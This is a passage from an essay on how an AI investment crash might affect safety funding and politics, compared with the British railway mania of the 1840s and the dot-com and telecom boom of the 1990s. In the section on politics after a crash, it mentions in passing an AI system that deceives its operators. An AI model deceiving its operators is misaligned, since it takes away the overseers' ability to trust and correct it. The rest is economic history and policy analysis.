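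Cheap chips probably wouldn't create serious rivals to the largest companies. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin, argues that newcomers with three-year-old chips couldn't challenge companies that can afford the latest ones. But a criminal who wants to run an existing model doesn't have to compete with those companies, so cheap chips could increase misuse even if they did little to advance the most capable models.

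Several forum readers expected stronger companies to absorb failing AI developers, with Microsoft taking over OpenAI, for example. Each remaining developer would have fewer rivals to race against, and inspectors would have fewer companies to watch. But mergers would also concentrate power, and a buyer might care less about safety than the company it bought.

A crash centred on the United States could also change its race with China. Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China has less to lose from a crash because it concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. If American compute stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. Long before then, American officials who see AI as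 a race would probably want to subsidise the industry.

### Who would pay for safety

Much of the money for independent safety work comes from people who got rich from technology, and the next large increase depends on AI shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only part of this would go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations.

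Anthropic has since gone public, but its shares will fund less research if their price falls. A crash would therefore cut funding for both outside safety researchers and the companies they study. If AI development also slowed, the researchers would have more time to do their work, but there might be fewer of them.

Company managers would also have to choose what to cut. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 14%. If the chance is 75%, the same policy lowers it to 51%. Gan assumes the 25% and 75% figures, so the results show only how much safety research could matter if it works as modeled.

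A company short of cash would be tempted to cut safety research, because it brings in no revenue. But it could also save money by cutting capability research. One of Remmelt's readers describes a downward spiral in which models stop improving quickly, investors withdraw, companies cut costs, and the models improve even less. That would be good for safety if companies mainly cut capability research.

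It is hard to say whether a collapse would lead companies to cut safety work. Remmelt mentions that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. OpenAI did this during a boom, so companies can cut safety work even when they have money.

### Politics after a crash

Leicht expects a crash to do its worst damage in politics. People who work on AI policy have spent years telling politicians that AI will be bigger than they think, often citing investment figures as evidence, and politicians would remember this after a crash. Laws against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable because neither American party is naturally inclined to support them. The right dislikes regulation, and the left distrusts predictions of rapid progress that come from Silicon Valley.

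Leicht advises these advocates to go quiet after a crash and return when interest picks up. Someone who protests that they only predicted progress in the technology might be right, but he thinks repeating this would just remind people of the contrast. He suspects that Sam Altman talks about a bubble so that he will have something to point to later. Leicht also thinks a crash could help by separating the debate about advanced AI from the fortunes of AI products, which he thinks conceal some of the largest risks, such as those from models that companies use only internally.

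Remmelt argues that a crash would be the best moment to win restrictions. Executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Remmelt thinks it is riskier to wait for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change people's minds, because by then AI would already be very capable and the industry might still raise money to develop supposedly safer versions.

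Remmelt and Leicht disagree less than their advice suggests. Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, and so wants a broader movement that includes artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, families harmed by deepfakes and some Christians. Leicht expects a similar backlash but fears it, because he thinks populists would use it to push aside more careful policy.

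Whether the backlash made AI safer would depend on the laws it produced. A ban on new data centers, which Scherer says Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez already support, would slow the development of the next models even if nobody who voted for it believed in superintelligence. A law against deepfakes would do little about an AI system that deceives its operators. Legislators are unlikely to require tests for dangerous capabilities if they have decided that AI doesn't work.

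One of Remmelt's readers doubted there would be much of a backlash, since the people who lost money would be investors who are used to losing bets. That seems too optimistic if a crash reached ordinary people's savings. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that the Federal Reserve would probably step in with huge amounts of cash, and that another bailout of the rich could feed populist movements.

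A bailout could also give the government leverage, because a company that needs public money can't easily refuse inspectors. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the Great Depression led to new regulation under Franklin Roosevelt. Much of it dealt with banks and securities, which had just failed. After an AI crash, the obvious lesson would again be about debt and share prices, and someone would still have to persuade legislators to worry about misaligned models.

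The autumn of 2026 was a small test of Leicht's prediction. The Nasdaq share index fell 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), yet Amodei published his proposals for legislation ten days later. Leicht considers the AI companies the most exposed to a loss of credibility, but the fall didn't silence them. It is too early to know whether it made politicians less willing to listen to them.

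### Whether effective altruists have bet on the boom

Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, accuses effective altruists of sharing the optimism that drives AI investment. Bouchard hopes a crash will cause the kind of soul-searching that followed the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors. Bouchard doesn't expect funding for the movement to run out, but thinks a crash would be a strong sign that the movement's optimism was misplaced.

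Bouchard fears that people will avoid admitting their predictions were wrong, either by reinterpreting what happened or by postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done every year with self-driving cars. During 2025, the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033.

The first person to reply accepted that effective altruists overestimate how near AGI is and will lose some credibility, but argued that a 10% chance of AGI soon would still justify the movement's spending, which the reply put at a few hundred million dollars a year. Bouchard had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, but many of those experts could still believe in a 10% chance. Another reader objected that the money might have done more good elsewhere, for example in nuclear disarmament, and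 that some AI safety proposals, such as an arms race with China, could make matters worse.

Another reply undermines the claim that effective altruists and investors have made the same bet. Its author had read every analyst's report they could find and had never seen AGI treated as a serious possibility. Even the optimistic analysts expected a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet. The author still thought that a crash would count against AGI, and drew a comparison with chess: a computer that plays well shows little about AGI, but if computers couldn't play competently, AGI would be a long way off. The comparison works if AI shares fall because the systems can't handle ordinary office work, but not if they fall because competitors cut their prices.

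How much credibility an advocate stands to lose also depends on what they predicted. Suppose one advocate gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another gave it 80%. If it doesn't arrive, the first will have given the actual outcome 4.5 times as much probability as the second (90% versus 20%). A crash in 2027 wouldn't settle which of them was right, but Leicht expects politicians to draw their conclusions from it without waiting until 2030.

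## The British railway mania of the 1840s

The railway mania is a useful comparison for the AI boom because its outcome is known. In the mid-1840s, British investors bought shares in hundreds of planned railways. Share prices then fell by about two thirds, and many families lost their savings, but the railways changed how the whole country travelled. The bubble argument assumes that if prices are badly wrong, the belief in the technology is wrong too. Historians can test this assumption against the railways by checking the share prices and the belief in the technology separately.

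### Ten percent down

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell it their land. Promoters advertised a scheme in the press and invited people to apply for shares. Successful applicants paid a deposit of about 10% and promised to pay the rest later. By the end of November the promoters had to submit their plans to Parliament, with signed promises for three quarters of the capital. The following year a committee of five members decided whether the line could go ahead. The members had to declare that they had no personal interest in it. If the committee approved the line, the company started building and demanded the remaining money from shareholders in instalments, known as calls.

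Buying these partly paid shares was like betting with borrowed money. Suppose an investor has paid £2 towards a £20 share, and the market comes to believe that the fully paid share will be worth £22. The right to get it for another £18 is now worth £4, so a 10% rise in the value of the railway has doubled the investor's money. If the fully paid share looks likely to be worth only £18, the £2 is gone and the investor still owes £18. (A company could sue shareholders who didn't pay, or take back their shares.)

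*Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) measured this effect using the prices of railway shares listed in London from 1843 to 1850. Investors who got new shares from the promoters in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading made 107% on average. If the shares had been fully paid, they would have made at most about 7%. By the end of 1845, 186 new railways had listed shares with a total face value of £158 million, but investors had paid in only £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of them.

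Promoters sent Parliament 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845. In November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 new projects that would have cost £563 million, about eleven times the government's annual budget. The table shows what Parliament approved and what companies built. The mileage and revenue figures come from two studies by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012). The investment figures come from estimates that Campbell cites.

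| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Railway investment, share of GDP | Annual revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | – | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | – | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | 5.7% | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 6.7% | £2,870 |
| 1848 | – | 5,127 | 4.7% | £2,560 |
| 1849 | – | 5,996 | – | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | – | £2,080 |

In 1847 the railways employed about twice as many construction labourers as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko. The AI buildout is smaller relative to the economy. Four technology giants plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, which is less than 3% of American GDP.

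The crash took almost five years. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, date the peak of the railway share index to 8 August 1845. The index had fallen 18% by the end of November and reached its lowest point, 66% below the peak, on 19 April 1850. Railway companies' calls for further instalments on their shares made the fall worse, because shareholders had to sell some shares to pay the instalments on others. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of a call, but recovered about half of that within a few weeks.

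The railway network more than doubled while share prices were falling, and even in 1850 companies invested more than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none. This fits Leicht's expectation that AI development would continue after a crash because companies have already committed much of the money.

### The total that nobody checked

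Railway companies hired specialists called traffic takers to forecast their revenue. A traffic taker estimated the existing traffic on the roads and canals along the route, assumed that the railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches did, and calculated their total fares.

This crude method had worked well during a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. Six of the railways planned in 1836 were together earning 80% of their forecast revenue by 1843, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 the forecasts from that period were right to within 5 or 10%. The engineers' cost estimates were much less accurate. The six lines cost twice as much as planned, so they earned 4.5% a year on their capital instead of the promised 10.3%. But other investments paid even less, and shareholders were satisfied. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls the 1830s boom a wildly speculative mania that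 made money for its investors. The boom had also gone through a crash, which people later decided had been premature. Investors in 1845 therefore had a recent reason to ignore anyone who called railway shares a bubble.

They also believed that traffic always exceeded the forecasts. Promoters encouraged this belief by quoting passenger numbers instead of revenue. In 1846, 13 established railways carried 2.3 times as many passengers as the traffic takers had predicted, but many made short trips or bought cheap tickets, so revenue roughly matched the predictions. The science writer Dionysius Lardner added to the confusion by advising investors in December 1835 to expect twice as many passengers as the coaches had carried. By the following August the figure had grown to four times as many, and railway companies were quoting it as scientific fact.

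Almost nobody added up how much revenue all the new railways would need, but Odlyzko does so using figures available at the time. By late 1846 investors were committed to a network costing at least £200 million, and they expected profits of 10% a year, or £20 million. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed to take in £30 million a year by about 1850, up from £6 million in 1845. The greatest enthusiasts expected a £400 million network, which would have needed £60 million a year.

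Investors could also have estimated how much traffic railways could win. Licence records suggested that people in Britain travelled about 358 million miles by stagecoach in 1834. If railways doubled that and charged everyone 2 pence a mile, roughly a first-class fare, they would take in about £6 million a year (at 240 pence to the pound). Even if freight brought in as much again, the total would be £12 million. Their actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

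A forecast for one line could look sensible even when several companies were counting on the same passengers. The promoters of a line to Harrogate expected £20,000 a year, but it brought in £10,557 because two other railways also went there. Leicht sees the same problem in AI, where investors are making bets that can't all pay off.

High building costs also reduced investors' returns. In an extreme case that Odlyzko describes, the promoters of the East Anglian Railway told Parliament that it would cost £8,786 a mile to build and earn £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 it earned £687 a mile. Even if the trains had cost nothing to run, the company would have made only 3.7% a year on the money spent.

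### Whether the investors were naive

Many investors in the railway mania had experience of business or finance. Campbell and Turner studied the lists of subscribers to new railways that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants had promised 31% of the capital, and about a quarter of all members of Parliament had subscribed. In Scotland, where the researchers could compare the names with lists of bank shareholders, at least 31% of railway subscribers already owned bank shares. Women and clergymen had promised just 1.2% of the capital, despite the legend that the mania drew in widows, clergymen and other people who knew nothing about business. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who lost money on railway shares, was not a typical investor.

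These lists are incomplete. The 1846 list covers only people who had subscribed £2,000 or more, and subscribers could quickly sell to buyers who appear on no list. The shareholder records of one established company, the Great Western Railway, help fill these gaps. Among its shareholders, women and inexperienced investors were more likely than others to buy late and lose money. So inexperienced investors did lose money, but they supplied too little of the money invested to have caused the boom.

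Fraud doesn't explain much either. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, stole from his shareholders and falsified accounts. Odlyzko argues that such fraud hid the poor profits for a while but didn't cause them. Campbell and Turner found that members of the committees promoting new lines did no better on their investments than other experienced people, and tended to back lines that were less successful in the long run.

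Campbell even denies that the new shares were overpriced. At the peak, a fully paid share in a new railway would have cost at most 18% more than its face value. Companies in other industries were paying dividends of about 4.5% of their share price, so a new railway had to pay 5.3% of face value to give investors the same return. Established railways paid 7.2% in their best year, and the prospectuses of new ones promised 7.9% on average. Campbell treats 5.3% as a minimum because it doesn't account for the years before a line opened or the risk that it never would. A bigger weakness is that the comparison relies on promised dividends, which Odlyzko thinks investors should have checked. In *Myopic rationality in a Mania* (2012), Campbell found that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead.

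Odlyzko calls the mania a "collective hallucination", while Campbell calls the investors rational but short-sighted. Their evidence conflicts less than these descriptions suggest. A Manchester merchant might know a great deal about business and the towns along a proposed line, but that knowledge would not reveal an error that appeared only in the national total. If most buyers sincerely expected dividends of 8 or 10%, the mania was largely a bad forecast, not a bubble in the strict sense. But buyers who planned to sell on the first day were certainly relying on the next buyer, and it is hard to know how many there were.

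The best-known critics of the mania missed the error too. *The Times*, the *Economist* and the businessman James Morrison warned that railways were taking too much capital from the rest of the economy. None of them doubted that the new lines would be profitable, and Morrison worried that railways would earn too much because they had no competition. Odlyzko suspects that these warnings encouraged people to invest. If so, the warnings were sincere but also worked as advertisements, which is how critics of AI companies describe warnings about AI today.

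### What passengers gained

Economic historians often measure the value of railways by their social saving, which is how much more people would have paid to make the same journeys by other means. For each kind of passenger, the saving is the distance travelled multiplied by the difference in cost per mile between the train and the next best alternative.

Gary Hawke, who first made this calculation for England and Wales, estimated that passengers saved about £48 million in 1865, or 7.3% of the two countries' GDP. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, found two large errors in that figure. Hawke had assumed that without trains, each first-class passenger would have paid 2 shillings a mile to hire a private carriage, but that price was for the whole carriage, which could carry three or four people. He had also assumed that third-class passengers would have taken a coach, when most would have walked.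 Correcting these errors and making a smaller adjustment for season tickets reduced the estimated saving to £16.7 million.

Leunig then added the value of the time that passengers saved, which Hawke had left out. A third-class passenger going ten miles in 1865 could walk for free in four hours or take the train for 10 pence in 27 minutes. These passengers earned about 6.5 pence an hour, so the three and a half hours saved were worth about 23 pence, which left the passenger 13 pence better off after the fare. Across all classes, the time saved was worth £15.5 million, bringing the total to £32.2 million, or 5% of GDP.

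Much of this time was leisure, so its value never appeared in GDP. Leunig argues in a survey of the method that it should still be counted as a benefit, because travellers would have been willing to pay for it. National income, like profits, can therefore exclude a large part of a technology's benefits.

The saving grew from about 2% of GDP in 1850 to 10% by the end of the century and 14% in 1912. These figures overstate the benefit, since many people would not have made their trips on foot. Allowing for that, Leunig puts the gain in 1912 at about 6% of GDP. Even this figure depends on how people would have travelled without trains, and by 1912 some could have cycled. On the other hand, the estimates leave out freight.

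The mania of the 1840s accounts for only part of this. According to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022), another boom in that decade added about as many miles of track. The railways' effects also had limits. Leunig cites work by Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu, who found that the railways did not cause British industry to relocate, since earlier forms of transport had already allowed factories to settle in efficient locations.

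### The American crash of 1873

WFDD's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) compares AI to the American railroads instead. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed while trying to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and a financial panic followed. British railways in the 1840s had raised most of their money from individual shareholders, who could lose their savings without bringing down a bank, although a parliamentary committee still named railway spending as one cause of a commercial crisis in 1847. The AI boom increasingly relies on debt, so 1873 is the closer parallel for the financial danger. The two crashes were equally poor evidence about the technology. The Northern Pacific, for example, completed its line to the west coast in 1883.

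### Which promises came true

The table compares what enthusiasts claimed or assumed in the 1830s and 1840s with what happened.

| Claim | Result by about 1850 | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain will have at least 20,000 miles of railway by about 1850 | 6,621 miles | About 24,000 miles in the early 1920s | Right, decades late |
| Railways will take in £60 million a year by about 1850 | £15 million in 1852 | £109 million in 1905 | Right, decades late |
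| Railways will carry four times as many passengers as coaches did | Roughly true on established lines | The average person took a train every other week by 1891 | Right |
| New lines will cost about £20,000 a mile | They cost 50–100% more | – | Wrong |
| Shareholders will earn 8–10% a year | Shares had fallen by two thirds | Railways earned under 4% a year on their capital from 1872 to 1914 | Wrong |
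| Railways will make horses nearly obsolete | Demand for horses rose | Motor vehicles replaced them | Wrong about the cause |

The enthusiasts were most accurate about how much people would use the railways, and least accurate about costs and profits. Someone who concluded from 1850 share prices that railways had been oversold would have been right about the dividends but wrong about the eventual size of the network. That counts against the "weak technology" version of the bubble argument. The railways fit the "early technology" version better, because the network and its revenue took decades longer than investors had allowed to reach the expected size.

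The railways' effect on horses shows how predictions of social change can go wrong. Britain needed more horses after the railways came, because people and goods still had to get to the station and a busier economy needed more carts. Both supporters and opponents of the railways had expected trains to replace horses. Opponents feared that the cavalry would have too few, and supporters looked forward to growing food on land used to feed horses.

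Landowners and lawyers gained first. Companies paid high prices for land, the value of nearby property rose, and lawyers collected fees on every contested line, whether or not Parliament approved it. Among passengers, the well-off initially received nearly all of the benefit. Railway companies did not fully realise until after 1870 that they could make money by carrying large numbers of poorer people at low fares, and they did so partly under pressure from new laws and the threat of nationalisation. By the mid-1890s, third-class passengers were receiving about half of the total benefit.

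The railways' owners kept little of the benefit. *Railways as patient capital* argues that private companies struggle to earn income from a railway's wider benefits, which helps explain why governments own or regulate most of the world's railways. In 1855 the *Economist* wrote that Britain's railways were an honour to the country as machinery but that "commercially, they are great failures." Most of the benefit to third-class passengers came later.

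## The dot-com and telecom boom of the 1990s

In the late 1990s investors overpaid for shares in internet companies, the dot-coms, and also financed far more fibre-optic cable than anyone could use. Both booms collapsed after March 2000, but the number of internet users kept growing. Enthusiasts and sceptics of the period left predictions with known dates, so both sides' predictions can be checked against what happened.

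### The dot-coms

The Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, stood at just over 1,000 in August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000. By September 23, 2002 it had fallen 77%, to 1,185. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) estimates the lost market value at $4.4 trillion. The index didn't close above its old record until April 2015, so people who bought at the top waited 15 years to get their money back, even before adjusting for inflation.

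Amazon sold less than $16 million of books in 1996 and $148 million in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's April 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and late 2001 and didn't regain their peak until 2009, although its sales rose every year.

Goldfarb and colleagues found that about half of the dot-coms they studied survived. People usually guess that 90% failed, according to VentureBeat. The researchers started with 1,142 business proposals that entrepreneurs had sent to a single venture capital fund, and kept the 788 internet companies that had built a website and had something to sell. In 2004, 48% of these were still offering their service. That count includes 57 companies that others had bought, and without them the figure is about 41%.

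From 2000 to 2004, an average of about 14% of the remaining dot-coms closed each year. American carmakers closed at a rate of 15% a year between 1900 and 1909. Tyre makers closed at 10% a year before 1921, and 30% of them closed that year. The dot-coms thus closed at about the same rate as companies in other young industries, and people remember them for mass failure largely because their share prices collapsed.

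Goldfarb and colleagues trace the boom to a belief in "Get Big Fast", the strategy of growing so quickly that rivals can't establish themselves. Investors who believed in it put large sums into each company, and the average size of an internet deal nearly quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000. Venture capitalists could see what kind of company their competitors were backing but not the evidence behind the decision. After enough similar deals, ignoring their own doubts and following the others seemed sensible. Nobody had good evidence about whether the strategy worked until the Christmas season of 1999, when few internet companies made a profit.

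In their data, companies with venture capital survived no more often than companies without it. Investors were wrong about how to make money from the internet. An investor could be right about how many people would shop online and still lose everything on Pets.com, one of the failures Coy mentions.

The crash also hurt ventures that had not followed the strategy. New commitments to venture funds for internet companies fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that the funds' backers had stopped trusting them to choose well, even though many good opportunities remained.

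### The fibre glut

The telecoms crash destroyed half a million jobs and $2 trillion in market value, according to a BusinessWeek article in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Government Role in Promoting the Future of the Telecommunications Industry* (2006), the record of a hearing in October 2002. The $2 trillion overlaps with the $4.4 trillion above, since the Nasdaq included many telecoms companies. Companies wasted much less money on cable. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes an estimate by Odlyzko, who also studied the railway mania, that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

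They built those networks partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. According to *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, the claim first appeared formally in 1997, when a paper by the software company Inktomi attributed it to Michael O'Dell, the chief scientist of UUNet. UUNet, owned by the phone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links between local networks. The Department of Commerce used the figure twice in its 1998 report, once as UUNet's estimate and once as fact. The Associated Press then attributed it to the government.

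WorldCom officials later conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, and said the figure had described the network's capacity. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it had routinely counted capacity as traffic.

Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at the phone company AT&T, had already estimated internet traffic in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998). They started with home users. About 20 million accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading 5,000 bits a second, would produce roughly 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Offices had more computers than homes, so they expected the total to be at least twice that. They then looked at the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. They assumed this was 30% of all traffic, which gave a total of about 4,000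 terabytes a month.

Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that internet traffic had grown about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the general public online. Before and after those two years, it roughly doubled each year. UUNet's figure was therefore fairly accurate for 1996, but people kept repeating it after growth had slowed. Coffman and Odlyzko called the Commerce Department's report inaccurate in October 1998, 17 months before the Nasdaq peaked.

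Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. American backbone traffic was about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) calculate in *Growth of the Internet* that if traffic had doubled every three months, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each American user would have had to download 5 million bits a second, day and night, about 170 times the capacity of a typical home modem in 1998. They estimate that actual traffic was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month.

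The builders' second mistake, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, was to apply the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, most of which carried phone calls and companies' private data. The shares and growth rates in the first two columns below come from the paper, and the third column follows from them.

| Part of the US long-distance network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (whole network in 1997 = 100) |
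|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold in the four years to the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the length of their fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so capacity grew 500-fold. This would have looked cautious to anyone who believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, because at that rate it would grow 25,000-fold in four years.

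The price of a fast business connection between New York and London fell 95% in three years, to $6,000 a month, according to the BusinessWeek article. Only 1–2% of potential long-distance capacity in North America and Europe was in use. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt. However, Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising, so the industry had plenty of customers but had built enough capacity for many times more.

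### Why engineers kept quiet

Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. In *off-topic*, a 2010 post on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko summarised what they told him about why they kept quiet. Some felt loyalty to a small profession. Managers at Genuity, a large internet provider, feared that contradicting the claim would make people think the company was losing customers to faster-growing rivals. Saying that the internet was exploding also helped a manager get a bigger budget without much scrutiny.

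Odlyzko saw this at AT&T. In 2000 its internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that the company's own researchers had published a much lower figure. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year while total traffic was doubling, so its market share was doubling each year. When Odlyzko explained this to the division's managers and engineers, many seemed disappointed. They had believed in the tenfold growth, and the idea that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get funding.

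This is a much better precedent for the interested-witness version of the bubble argument than anything in the history of AI warnings. UUNet profited from the claim, and insiders who knew better had reasons not to correct it. But Coffman and Odlyzko refuted the claim by measuring traffic, not by pointing to UUNet's motives. The same claim would have been true in 1996, when UUNet also had an interest in making it.

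People could also confuse capacity with use again. AI companies' spending on chips and data centers shows how much capacity they expect to need. Customers' payments for AI are better evidence of how much they use it, though circular financing can distort those payments too.

It is also unclear how much of the surplus fibre was ever useful. American companies installed about 19 million miles of fibre in 2011, the most since 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Industry Fiber Optic Building Spree* (2012). If the old cable had met later demand, companies would have had less reason to lay so much more. A contributor to NANOG's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* had the impression that companies never switched on much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre became available, though they did use some of the empty conduits. AI chips have short useful lives, so they could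 lose their value even faster.

### What the enthusiasts predicted

The table scores some of the period's claims about the internet and computers. The forecasts with dates come from the Commerce Department's report, which often quoted other people's estimates. The claims about shopping, newspapers, work and government come from the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who attributed them to visionaries in 1995 to mock them.

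| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people will be online by 2005 | About a billion were | Right, on time |
| Personal computers will handle 100 billion instructions a second by 2012 | Fast desktop chips reached this by about 2011 | Right, on time |
| Businesses will trade $300 billion of goods and services over the internet by 2002 | US estimates exceeded $1 trillion, but included trade over older private networks | Probably right |
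| Shopping will move from malls to networks | About 1% of US retail sales were online in 2000, under 5% in 2010 and 16% in 2024 | Partly right, decades late |
| People will get their newspapers online | US newspapers' advertising revenue peaked around 2005, then more than halved in ten years | Right, a decade late |
| Employees will work from home | About 3% of US workers mainly did so in 2000, 6% in 2019 and 18% in 2021 | Right for a minority, after a pandemic |
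| Networks will make government more democratic | No general improvement followed | Wrong so far |
| A "long boom" will lift the economy for 25 years | Recessions began in 2001 and 2007, and productivity growth slowed from about 2005 | Wrong |

Forecasts of computing power and the number of users did best. Predictions that people would change how they shopped or worked took much longer to come true, and the political prediction failed. Kokotajlo's forecasts about AI show a similar split.

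Most of these changes were still at an early stage when the dot-com crash came. In the 20 years after 2002, newspapers lost most of their advertising to the internet, and online sales grew to a sixth of all retail. But in 2002 a person could have concluded that the internet had been oversold, because the Nasdaq had fallen 77%, shopping malls were full and newspapers were profitable.

### Productivity

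Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. An hour's work in 2004 therefore produced about 14% more than it would have if growth had stayed at 1.5% a year.

The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s to companies' use of information technology and to more efficient production of computers. Robert Gordon, of Northwestern University, argues that the gains were large but could happen only once. Companies replaced paper files, typewriters and manual stock-keeping with computers, and by the mid-2000s most had finished. John Fernald, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was strongest in industries that made information technology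 or used a lot of it, which fits Gordon's account.

Another explanation is that the statistics leave out free services such as search and online maps, just as they left out the leisure time that railways saved. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested this idea and found that even generous estimates of those services' value fall far short of the output lost to the slowdown.

Share prices were a poor guide to productivity growth. Productivity grew quickly in 2002 and 2003, when internet shares were near their lowest, and slowed a few years later while the Nasdaq was recovering. Contemporary opinion was not much better. In 1998, when faster productivity growth had already begun, the Commerce Department noted that there was little direct evidence of computers raising productivity in most other industries. McNamee's complaint about AI is similar.

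### The sceptics

Stoll had been online for two decades when he published his essay in Newsweek in February 1995. The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet?* (2015) quotes his response to the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet: "Uh, sure." Amazon opened in July 1995. Stoll also called the internet "oversold", but that did not help investors either, because even at its lowest point in 2002, the Nasdaq was well above its level when he wrote.

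Stoll was right that the internet had no editors and would fill with unreliable information. He thought this would keep it from being very useful, but billions of people adopted it anyway, and bad information became a worldwide problem. He later called the essay his "1995 howler", according to the Houston Press. A flaw that seems to make a technology worthless can become a source of harm once the technology spreads. People who expect AI's errors to limit its influence could be making the same mistake.

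The economist Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel prize, made a more specific forecast in the magazine Red Herring in June 1998. Enthusiasts cited Metcalfe's law, which says that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its number of users. Krugman replied that most people have nothing to say to each other. He expected the internet's growth to slow drastically, and thought that by 2005 its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's" (quoted in Econlib, 2014).

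Krugman's forecast about growth was wrong. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of his prediction, and the productivity figures after 2005 give it some support. But Krugman had also predicted that productivity growth would fall, and Econlib (2010) notes that it didn't. He later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom.

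Krugman did better on share prices. He criticised *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book predicting that the Dow Jones share index would reach 36,000 within a few years. The index did not reach that level until 2021. When his criticism came up on an internet mailing list in May 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was puzzled by the remark about the fax machine. Bostrom thought that Cisco, which made internet equipment, must alone be worth more than the world's fax industry. Hanson (2000), in *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, replied that Krugman was worth reading but not always right.

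Bostrom was right about the internet, but Cisco's share price was a bad reason to think so. The shares had peaked about six weeks earlier, lost more than 85% of their value by 2002, and didn't regain the peak until December 2025. If Cisco's high price had been good evidence that the internet mattered, its collapse would have been good evidence that the internet didn't. People make the same mistake in the other direction when they treat an AI investment bubble as evidence against claims that AI is dangerous.

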